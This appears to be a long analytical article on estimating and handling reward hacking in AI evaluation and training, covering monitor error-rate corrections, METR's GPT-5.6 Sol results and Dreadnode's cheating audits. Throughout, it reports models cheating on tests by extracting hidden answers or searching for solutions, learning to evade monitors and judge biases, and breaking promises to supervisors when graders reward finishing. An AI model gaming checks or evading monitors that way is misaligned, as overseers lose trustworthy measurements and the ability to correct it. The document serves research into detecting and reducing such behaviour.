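The formula can give impossible gaming rates. If this monitor flagged only 5% of cases, the estimate would be −1.7%, and if it flagged more than 78.6%, the estimate would exceed 100%. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a result means the assumed error rates don't fit the data. In a small sample this may be due to chance, but it can also mean that the error rates came from cases unlike the ones under test. Reporting a negative estimate as zero would hide the mismatch.

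If recall equals the false positive rate, the denominator is zero. The monitor then flags gaming and honest work equally often, so its flags contain no information. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) states the usual assumption that recall is higher, but the formula also works for a monitor that is worse than chance if its error rates are known. In practice, the correction is unstable when the two rates are close, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes. With a recall of 20% and a false positive rate of 15%, a one-point change in the flag rate moves the estimate by 20 points.

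Uncertainty about the error rates matters as well. Suppose evaluators measured recall on $m_1$ gaming cases and the false positive rate on $m_0$ honest ones, then ran the monitor on $n$ new cases. The variance of the estimate is approximately

$$\frac{1}{(r-f)^2}\left[\frac{\phi(1-\phi)}{n} + \frac{r(1-r)\,b^2}{m_1} + \frac{f(1-f)(1-b)^2}{m_0}\right].$$

With 10,000 new cases, 205 labelled gaming cases and 995 labelled honest ones, the standard error is 1.1 points, and the estimate of 5.2% has a 95% interval of about 3.1% to 7.4%. Over 80% of the variance comes from the last term, so running the monitor on more cases would hardly reduce the error. With only 100 labelled honest cases, the standard error would be 3.2 points and the interval would include zero. When gaming is rare, labelling more honest cases improves the estimate most.

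In a medical example from Edwards and colleagues, 12 of 225 rapid HIV tests (5.3%) were positive in a survey of pregnant participants in East Africa. The correction reduced this to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 points. The standard error was so large largely because the study that measured the test's false positive rate included only 32 people without HIV. The usual interval also relies on a normal approximation, and *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* describes its performance as poor. One alternative is to resample both the labelled cases and the new ones many times and see how much the estimate varies.

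These intervals don't account for the risk that the error rates have changed. An evaluator who uses one set of rates for several models assumes that the monitor makes the same mistakes on each. When Akter and colleagues trained models to evade their stress test, the test had a recall of 68.7% and a false positive rate of 12.3%. If such a model gamed 5% of cases, a monitor with those rates would flag 15.1% of all cases. An evaluator who still used the rates from the example would estimate that 12.3% involved gaming, more than double the true rate. Error rates can also vary within one system's work. If long or difficult runs are the hardest to judge, a validation set of short, convenient ones will give the wrong correction.

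### When the monitor flags nothing

*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied a commercial agent that takes food and drink orders by chat. It looked for ordinary failures, such as losing track of the customer's order, but the arithmetic is the same as for gaming. In a batch of 100 test conversations, the automatic quality check flagged none, while human review confirmed 23 distinct defects. With a flag rate of zero, the formula gives zero or less.

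The check flagged a conversation only when the agent crashed, failed to reply or broke a fixed rule. An LLM judge also read the conversations and noted a suspected bug in 125 of a larger set of 220. The check did not use those notes, so it passed all 220.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that when a monitor raises no flags, evaluators can't infer anything about the true rate without collecting human labels. That is right when nobody has measured the monitor's recall. If evaluators knew that the recall was 20%, zero flags in 100 cases would still put the true rate below about 15%.

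When a monitor has low recall, the true rate implied by its flags depends heavily on its false positive rate. At a recall of 20%, a flag rate of 10% implies a true rate of 50% if the monitor raises no false alarms, but 33% if it wrongly flags one good case in twenty. Zhang and colleagues had not measured the false positive rate, and they present such figures only as illustrations.

### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

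Once people have confirmed that a run involved gaming, evaluators still have to decide how to score it. They can count it as a failure, count it as a success or discard it. METR (2026) tried all three when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, before the model's release.

METR measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, the test had more than 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day. METR defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallowed. In one task, GPT-5.6 extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In others, it packed exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. METR detected cheating more often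 in GPT-5.6 than in any other public model it had tested with the same type of agent program.

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Count as successes | more than 270 hours | not given |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |

METR didn't consider any of these a robust measurement of what the model could do. The estimate of 11.3 hours depends on which cheating runs METR caught and on its decision to count them as failures. The estimate of more than 270 hours is far outside the range where METR trusts its tasks. If the model appears to pass most of the longest tasks, the data don't show where its success rate drops to half, so the estimate has to be extrapolated to longer tasks it wasn't given. Discarding the cheating runs left no data for several of the long tasks that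 would have been most informative, which is why the interval for the resulting estimate extends to more than five years of full-time work.

METR relied on other evidence to judge the model. Benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI progress suggested that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models at software and research tasks. METR evaluated the model under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the published summary. METR says that their review changed none of its conclusions, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked any that depended on confidential information.

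### What each treatment assumes

The three treatments differ in what they assume the system would have achieved without gaming. Suppose it passed $s$ of $n$ runs honestly and gamed another $c$, and that it would have passed a share $h$ of those $c$ runs by honest work. Its honest score would then be

$$\frac{s + hc}{n}.$$

Counting gamed runs as failures sets $h$ to zero. Discarding them gives $s/(n-c)$, which is the same as assuming the system would have done as well on the gamed runs as on the others. Counting them as successes sets $h$ to 1 if every gamed run passed.

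In the security exercises that Kouremetis studied, the 22 models made 506 runs without a warning against cheating and passed 210 of them. Reviewers found signs of cheating in 78 of the passes (37.1%) and in 89 of the failed runs. The last column shows the share of these 167 runs that each treatment assumes the models could have passed honestly.

| Treatment | Calculation | Score | Assumed share |
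|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating runs fail | 132/506 | 26.1% | 0% |
| Cheating runs keep their original result | 210/506 | 41.5% | 47% |
| Discard cheating runs | 132/339 | 38.9% | 39% |

Kouremetis calls the 26.1% the solve rate and recommends that evaluators publish it. It accurately measures honest successes but can be much lower than the models' ability. Under the strictest warning, the same models solved 174 tasks honestly, or 34.4%. The 42 extra successes equal a quarter of the original 167 cheating runs, so the models could have solved at least some of the tasks they cheated on. Even 34.4% may be too low, because some cheating continued.

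Claude Opus 4.8 is an extreme case. Without a warning, it passed 19 of 23 tasks, 8 of them honestly, and cheated in 15 runs. Its score is 35% if evaluators count the cheating runs as failures, 83% if they keep the original results, and 100% if they discard those runs. It passed 20 tasks honestly (87%) with a milder warning and 14 (61%) with the strictest. Kouremetis warns that two runs of the same model can differ by about four tasks by chance, so its honest ability remains uncertain, but 35% is clearly too low.

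On other tasks, counting cheating as failure was about right. Without a warning, models passed three of the cryptography exercises 20 times, and every pass showed signs of cheating. With the two warnings, they produced only one honest solution across all three exercises. Models without a warning cheated in 64% to 86% of runs on these tasks, compared with 33% across all tasks. Discarding cheating runs therefore removes disproportionately many runs on hard tasks and makes the remaining sample too easy, much as METR lost data on its longest tasks.

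A transcript can help to estimate $h$ for a single run. On one exercise, Claude Sonnet 4.6 worked for more than 200 messages before it searched for a published solution, which suggests that it would have failed without one. On another, Claude Opus 4.8 began searching after fewer than 40 messages, so its run provides little evidence about whether it could have finished honestly. The most direct remedy is to remove the shortcut and repeat the task. If that is impossible, evaluators can publish the scores under all three treatments. A wide spread means that the system's capability remains uncertain.

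### Why Dreadnode found so much cheating

Kouremetis and the other three researchers work for Dreadnode, a security company that sells the platform they ran the tests on. Dreadnode has a commercial interest in showing that ordinary benchmark scores are unreliable, which is a good reason to check what the researchers counted as cheating.

Earlier audits of the same benchmark found far less cheating. CAISI reported 0.3%, counting only successful cheating, and Kouremetis also cites the Meerkat study, which found cheating in 16 of 464 successful runs (3.4%). Kouremetis attributes Dreadnode's higher rates partly to its auditing every run, including failures. That can't explain the gap with Meerkat, because Dreadnode's 37.1% and Meerkat's 3.4% are both shares of successful runs. Dreadnode's search for tampering and hidden files explains little of the gap either, since 161 of the 167 cheating runs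 it found involved web searches.

The definition of a forbidden search probably matters more. Meerkat counted runs that found a published solution or overwrote the tests. Dreadnode's judge counted a search as cheating if the query named the competition or asked for a solution, even if it returned nothing. A model that found nothing and then solved the task by itself would lose the point. The 37.1% is a reasonable estimate of how many successful runs broke Dreadnode's rules, but the share that depended on cheating must be lower if any of those searches didn't help.

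### Acting on flags during training

Developers may also act on a flag while a model is still in training, for example by stopping the run. With precision $p$, an automatic stop is worthwhile only if ending a bad run saves more than $(1-p)/p$ times the cost of ending a good one. This multiple is about 0.4 at a precision of 72% and about 8 at 11%.

*EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared several stopping rules for a computing platform shared by many customers. All the jobs were simulated with artificial training curves, 200 at a time, and about 80% of them stood for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In roughly 60% of the RLHF jobs, the score on a separate evaluation peaked and then fell, to represent gaming. In the rest, it kept rising.

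| Rule for stopping RLHF runs | Recall | False positive rate | Precision | Cut in average completion time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway through | 100% | 64.5% | 57.1% | 45% |
| When the training loss levels off | 38.3% | 24.7% | 57.0% | 3% |
| After two falls in a row in the evaluation score (EvalStop) | 99.3% | 1.5% | 98.3% | 9% |

Stopping every RLHF run halfway looked by far the most efficient rule, because it freed processors for other jobs. But it also ended 64.5% of healthy runs, a loss that completion times don't measure. The paper calls this the share of healthy RLHF runs, which can't be right, because the rule stops all of them. The figure would make sense if the healthy runs included other kinds of training job, which the rule doesn't stop.

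The same adjustment makes the loss-based rule look worse. It caught 38.3% of the gaming runs, but the published figures imply that it also stopped about 38% of the healthy RLHF runs. Its precision of 57.0% is almost the same as the share of RLHF runs that involved gaming. Its flags were therefore no better than picking RLHF runs at random, and they would give the correction formula no useful information. The training loss levelled off at about the same point whether or not a run involved gaming.

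EvalStop's own results come from a simulator that suits it, because the simulator represented gaming as a falling evaluation score, which is what EvalStop detects. The results therefore mainly show how well the rule copes with random noise. When Zhang and colleagues increased the noise well beyond what they consider typical, precision fell to 81.1% and recall to 69.6%. In real training, a model might learn to game the evaluation too, in which case its score would never fall. They say the main missing check is a test on real training records. EvalStop sensibly keeps the best version of the model from before the decline, so a false alarm loses only the improvement that would have come later.

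### What to publish with the score

A reader can judge a corrected score only if the report also gives the raw score, the rule for flagged cases and the monitor's error rates. Counts are more useful than percentages alone. Kouremetis published the numbers of runs, honest passes, cheating passes and cheating attempts for each model, so anyone who disagrees with counting cheating as failure can recalculate the scores.

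The rule should say what counts as gaming, whether failed attempts count, and whether a flag is enough or a person has to confirm it. The report should also give the detector's recall and false positive rate, the number of labelled cases behind each, and the systems those cases came from. Zhang, Wang and Lei likewise recommend that anyone reporting quality from an LLM judge also report the judge's measured recall. Dreadnode's audit falls short here because the researchers inspected several hundred transcripts to find the judge's weaknesses but relied on an earlier study for its accuracy. METR's summary gives the estimates under all three treatments, but not how many runs it flagged or how often its detection was wrong.

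Developers' reports often contain less. Kouremetis reviewed the documents of the seven companies whose models Dreadnode tested. Four of them evaluate cybersecurity skills, and none reported checking those results for cheating. Anthropic did exclude cheating runs from the software engineering scores in its report on Claude Opus 4.7. Developers who exclude runs also need to state whether those runs still count in the total, because in Dreadnode's data the score is 26.1% if they do and 38.9% if they don't.

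## When the monitor's verdicts shape the system

A monitor's published error rates may no longer be accurate once developers use its verdicts to train the system, choose among its outputs or make it try again. The verdicts then become another metric, and the system can score better on it either by gaming less or by gaming in ways the monitor misses.

Suppose a system games its metric 100 times in 1,000 runs. The monitor always detects the kind of gaming found in 80 of these cases and never detects the kind found in the other 20. The developers penalise flagged runs, continue training, and run the system another 1,000 times.

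| | Before penalties | After penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Gaming the monitor detects | 80 | 5 |
| Gaming the monitor misses | 20 | 45 |
| All gaming | 100 | 50 |
| Recall | 80% | 10% |

Flags have fallen by 94%, while gaming has fallen by only half. If the developers still assume a recall of 80%, they will divide the 5 flags by 0.8 and conclude that about 6 runs involved gaming, when 50 did.

Part of the reason is that a real monitor's misses follow a pattern. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, on programming problems with a loophole that let it pass without solving them. The model gained 3 points for passing and 0.5 for code that compiled, and lost 3 if the monitor flagged it. If a monitor catches 90% of gaming and misses the rest at random, a gamed answer scores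 0.8 points on average. An honest attempt scores higher, at about 1.25, assuming that it succeeds 35% of the time and is wrongly flagged 10% of the time. But if the monitor reaches 90% recall by catching most kinds of gaming every time and missing one kind completely, that kind would score 3.5 points every time, and training would favour it.

The experiments fit this explanation. Simulated monitors that made random errors, with accuracies of 70% and 90%, suppressed gaming at least as well as real monitors whose accuracy before training was equal or higher.

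### Training, discarding and retrying

A 2025 Alignment Forum post, *validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, argues that a test stays more useful if developers use it only to accept or reject finished models. The post is about misaligned models in general, but its arithmetic also applies to gaming. Suppose 10% of a team's training recipes produce honest models and the rest produce gaming ones, and a test passes 90% of honest models and 10% of gaming ones. The team tries recipes until one produces a model that passes. Honest passes and gaming passes are equally common ($0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.9 \times 0.1$), so that model has a 50% chance of being honest.

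If the team instead penalises failure during training, the chance will probably stay near 10%, according to the post. This assumes that a slight change is enough to make a gaming model pass.

Discarding models is expensive because only 18% of the recipes would pass, so the team would need between five and six complete training runs on average. The benefit also shrinks if honest models are rare or the test is weak. If 1% of models are honest and those are twice as likely to pass as gaming ones, a pass raises the chance that a model is honest only to about 2%. One commenter notes that the recipes may all succeed or fail together, so trying more of them would help little. In practice, developers also use earlier test results to decide what to try next, which brings them closer to training on the test. A reply, *when is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, argues that some measures are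 better used in training and others held out.

The same distinction applies to retrying individual runs. If the team in the invented example simply repeated every flagged run with the original system, about 22 of the final 1,000 runs would involve gaming, all of the kind the monitor misses. If the system also learned why each run was flagged, each retry could become a search for something the monitor doesn't flag.

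### A search that could lower its own bar

A search can weaken its monitor even if the model's weights never change. Gençay (2026), in *Can a search hold its own bar?*, studied language models that propose trading strategies, test them on past prices and revise them. The metric was the Sharpe ratio, a strategy's average return divided by the standard deviation of its returns. The best of a hundred worthless strategies will usually have a good Sharpe ratio by luck. Analysts normally correct for this after the search, but Gençay put the correction inside the loop, which accepted a strategy only if its score exceeded

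$$B = \sqrt{V}\,K(N).$$

Here $V$ is the variance of the scores so far and $N$ is the number of strategies tried. If all $N$ strategies were worthless, we would expect the luckiest to score $K(N)$ standard deviations above the average. For 100 strategies, $K(N)$ is about 2.5.

The search can also lower this bar, because it produces the scores that determine it. Adding a strategy with an average score reduces the spread of scores, $\sqrt{V}$, by a larger percentage than it raises $K$. Adding thirty such strategies to an existing thirty would raise $K$ by about 13% but reduce $\sqrt{V}$ by about 30%, lowering the bar by about 21%. Adding average strategies could therefore help to certify a strategy that had not improved.

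Gençay ran 53 searches with GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, most of them covering about 100 strategies. All 16 searches without the bar reported a strategy, while 36 of the 37 with it certified none. On later data not used in the search, the 95% interval for every selected strategy's Sharpe ratio included zero. The refusals therefore look reasonable, although the intervals were too wide to rule out a modest real gain.

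Gençay tested two hardened versions of the bar by inserting thirty near-average strategies into recordings of 12 searches. One version set a minimum for $V$ in advance, and the other never let the bar fall. The plain bar fell by a median of 0.18 and the version with a minimum $V$ by 0.05, while the other did not fall. After the insertions, a strategy cleared the plain bar in four of the 12 searches and each hardened version in one.

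It is unclear whether the models would find this exploit on their own. When GPT-4.1 was shown the plain bar, 69% of its strategies were near-duplicates of earlier ones, compared with 65% when it was shown only the raw results. With three searches per condition, that difference is too small to mean much. It is also unknown how often the stricter bars reject real improvements, because no search included a strategy known to be good. A bar that can only rise may also discourage exploration, since one unusual result can raise it permanently.

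### Learning a judge's biases

In rubric-based training, an LLM judge scores each answer against a list of criteria, and the scores become the reward. The judge's biases are usually unknown, so Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) introduced known biases in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. One judge scored the answers normally, and another added 0.5 whenever an answer had a chosen feature, such as particular words or self-praise. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on the combined score and logged the first judge's score separately.

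In six of eight runs, the combined score kept rising while the clean score levelled off or fell. The researchers dated the start of gaming to the point where the two scores had clearly separated and the planted feature was common among top-scoring answers. This point ranged from step 68 to step 478. Features that tended to accompany good answers early in training spread sooner. Self-praise did not tend to accompany good answers, and it spread last on both sets of tasks. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, the model trained with the self-praise bonus scored 36.1, compared with 47.4 for the same training without the bonus and 42.8 for the original model.

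Developers normally have no clean score to compare with, so Wang and colleagues built a detection agent that saw only the prompts, criteria, answers and combined scores from each training step. It compared early and late answers, guessed what the model had learned to exploit, and narrowed down when that began. The best version detected gaming in all six runs, and its estimates of when gaming began fell outside the researchers' reference ranges by a total of only 11 steps. Two simpler monitors that judged each step separately missed three of the six runs. A stock phrase can look harmless in one answer and become suspicious only when it spreads to all of them. All six runs involved gaming, so this comparison gives no false positive rate.

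This can happen without anyone planting a bias. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o-mini judged a model during training, and three stronger models from different companies checked its verdicts. Among the criteria that GPT-4o-mini newly marked as met at each checkpoint, the share that all three stronger models rejected rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science. With a better training judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and did not trend upwards.

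### Following what the grader wants

Besides learning one judge's quirks, a model could learn a more general strategy of working out what its grader rewards and doing that. Such a model behaves exactly like an honest one whenever the grader rewards honest work, so the low gaming rates of recent models don't show which kind they are. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI (2026) distinguished the two kinds in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* by changing what models believed about the grader.

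They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. For one copy, the documents said that the grader preferred one coding style and that users or OpenAI's leadership preferred the opposite. For the other copy, they swapped the preferences. The documents never described how AI systems behaved, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate. If both copies tend to use the style their documents said the grader preferred, the grader has more influence than the other party.

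The researchers applied this to four checkpoints from one training run of OpenAI's o3, without safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, later checkpoints sided more with the grader, though the increase was clear on some tests and uncertain on others. The results changed much less when the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and leadership.

They then replaced coding style with honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, and could finish the task only by breaking the promise.

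| Checkpoint | Broke promise: grader rewards finishing | Broke promise: grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint was already breaking the promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents. The large change came when it believed that the grader rewards honesty, and it then nearly stopped breaking the promise. If a monitor's verdicts are part of the reward, a model like this might behave well only where it expects the monitor to check.

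The evidence comes from one training run and mostly short tasks. OpenAI did not release these checkpoints, so the 87% does not estimate how often the released o3 or its successors would break a promise. Højmark and colleagues tested two released open models on a choice between two ways of writing a list in code. The grader's preference shifted gpt-oss-120b's choices by an average of 33 percentage points, but Kimi K2.5's by 2. In versions that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained until they learned to cheat on coding tests, the shifts were 86 and 15 points respectively. These results are weak evidence about honesty because the choice was a harmless one of style, but the difference between the two models suggests that released models vary widely in how much a grader's preference affects them.

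### The case for using the verdicts anyway

Training against a monitor can leave gaming in place while making it harder to detect. But not acting on the monitor's verdicts would leave known gaming uncorrected, and in the invented example the penalties prevented half of all gaming.

Wong and colleagues provide evidence that real gaming can fall too. Because they knew the loopholes, they could count gaming without relying on the monitor's flags. In one setting, a medical chatbot earned partial credit for agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis. Simple monitors helped little or not at all. Gaming was 22 to 23 points lower than in unmonitored training when the researchers lowered the flagging threshold, used easier training problems, and either used a stronger judge or handled flagged answers differently. That matched a model trained without the loophole, and the chatbot's performance fell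 by at most 1.2 points. In another setting, a model earned more for biographies packed with facts, even if some were false. There, an improved LLM judge reduced gaming by 86 points, compared with only 9 for a monitor that read the model's internal activity.

These results show that a fall in flags can reflect a real improvement, but developers need separate evidence to find out how much of the fall is due to improvement. The results come from one small model and known loopholes, so a monitor may not work as well against gaming nobody anticipated.

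### Safeguards and their costs

The most useful source of that evidence is a second monitor whose verdicts never affect training, selection or retries. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models with a cheap judge and had a stronger one grade answers every 20 steps. On medical questions, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. A constant bias in either judge could explain a gap between the scores but not their movement in opposite directions. The stronger judge cost about 20 times as much per token, so the researchers used it only for periodic checks. A team that also uses the stronger judge to choose the best checkpoint needs another evaluation for the final score.

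A second monitor can have the same blind spots as the first. In a test by Wong and colleagues, the judge used in training lost 43% of its accuracy, and three judges that the model had never trained against lost 30% to 34%. An audit can also fail because it applies the same incomplete criteria as the metric. Mahmoud and colleagues found that their panel preferred a trained medical model on 85.8% of prompts when following the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when judging overall quality without it. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. At least part of an audit should therefore judge the work without the metric's criteria.

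Developers can also limit what the system learns from each verdict by giving it only a pass or fail instead of a graded suspicion score or a written explanation, just as reporting coarse results slows overfitting to a held-out test. But a weak signal may not change the system's behaviour. Wong and colleagues found that stronger monitor signals suppressed more gaming but were more likely to teach the system to evade the monitor, while light, infrequent penalties did not reduce gaming.

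Fresh human review of unflagged runs can reveal gaming that every automated monitor misses. In the invented example, 45 of the 995 unflagged runs after training involve gaming. A random sample of 100 would have about a 99% chance of including at least one of them, if reviewers recognised it. Showing that undetected gaming had become more common would take many more reviews. Even with 400 reviews before the penalties and 400 after, the expected rise from 2.2% to 4.5% is less than two standard errors. Developers also have to keep reviewers' verdicts out of the reward, because training a model on human approval can teach it to mislead the people judging it.

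Rotating the tests makes any one weakness a less reliable source of reward. Yang and colleagues randomly removed some of the rubric's criteria at each training step, and graded all answers to the same question on the same remaining criteria to keep the scores comparable. For their largest model, removing about half the criteria raised the average score the stronger judge gave late in training by 2 points on medical questions and 7 on science. Removing 60% made the medical result slightly worse than with no rotation, perhaps because too few criteria remained to cover what makes a good answer.

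Rotation also works less well when criteria overlap. If two criteria reward the same thing and each has a 50% chance of removal, both disappear only 25% of the time. Removing them together raises this to 50%, and grouping similar criteria this way improved the results further. Rotation slowed the decline but didn't stop it. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell 16.4 points from its peak with half the criteria removed, compared with 21.5 points with a fixed rubric.
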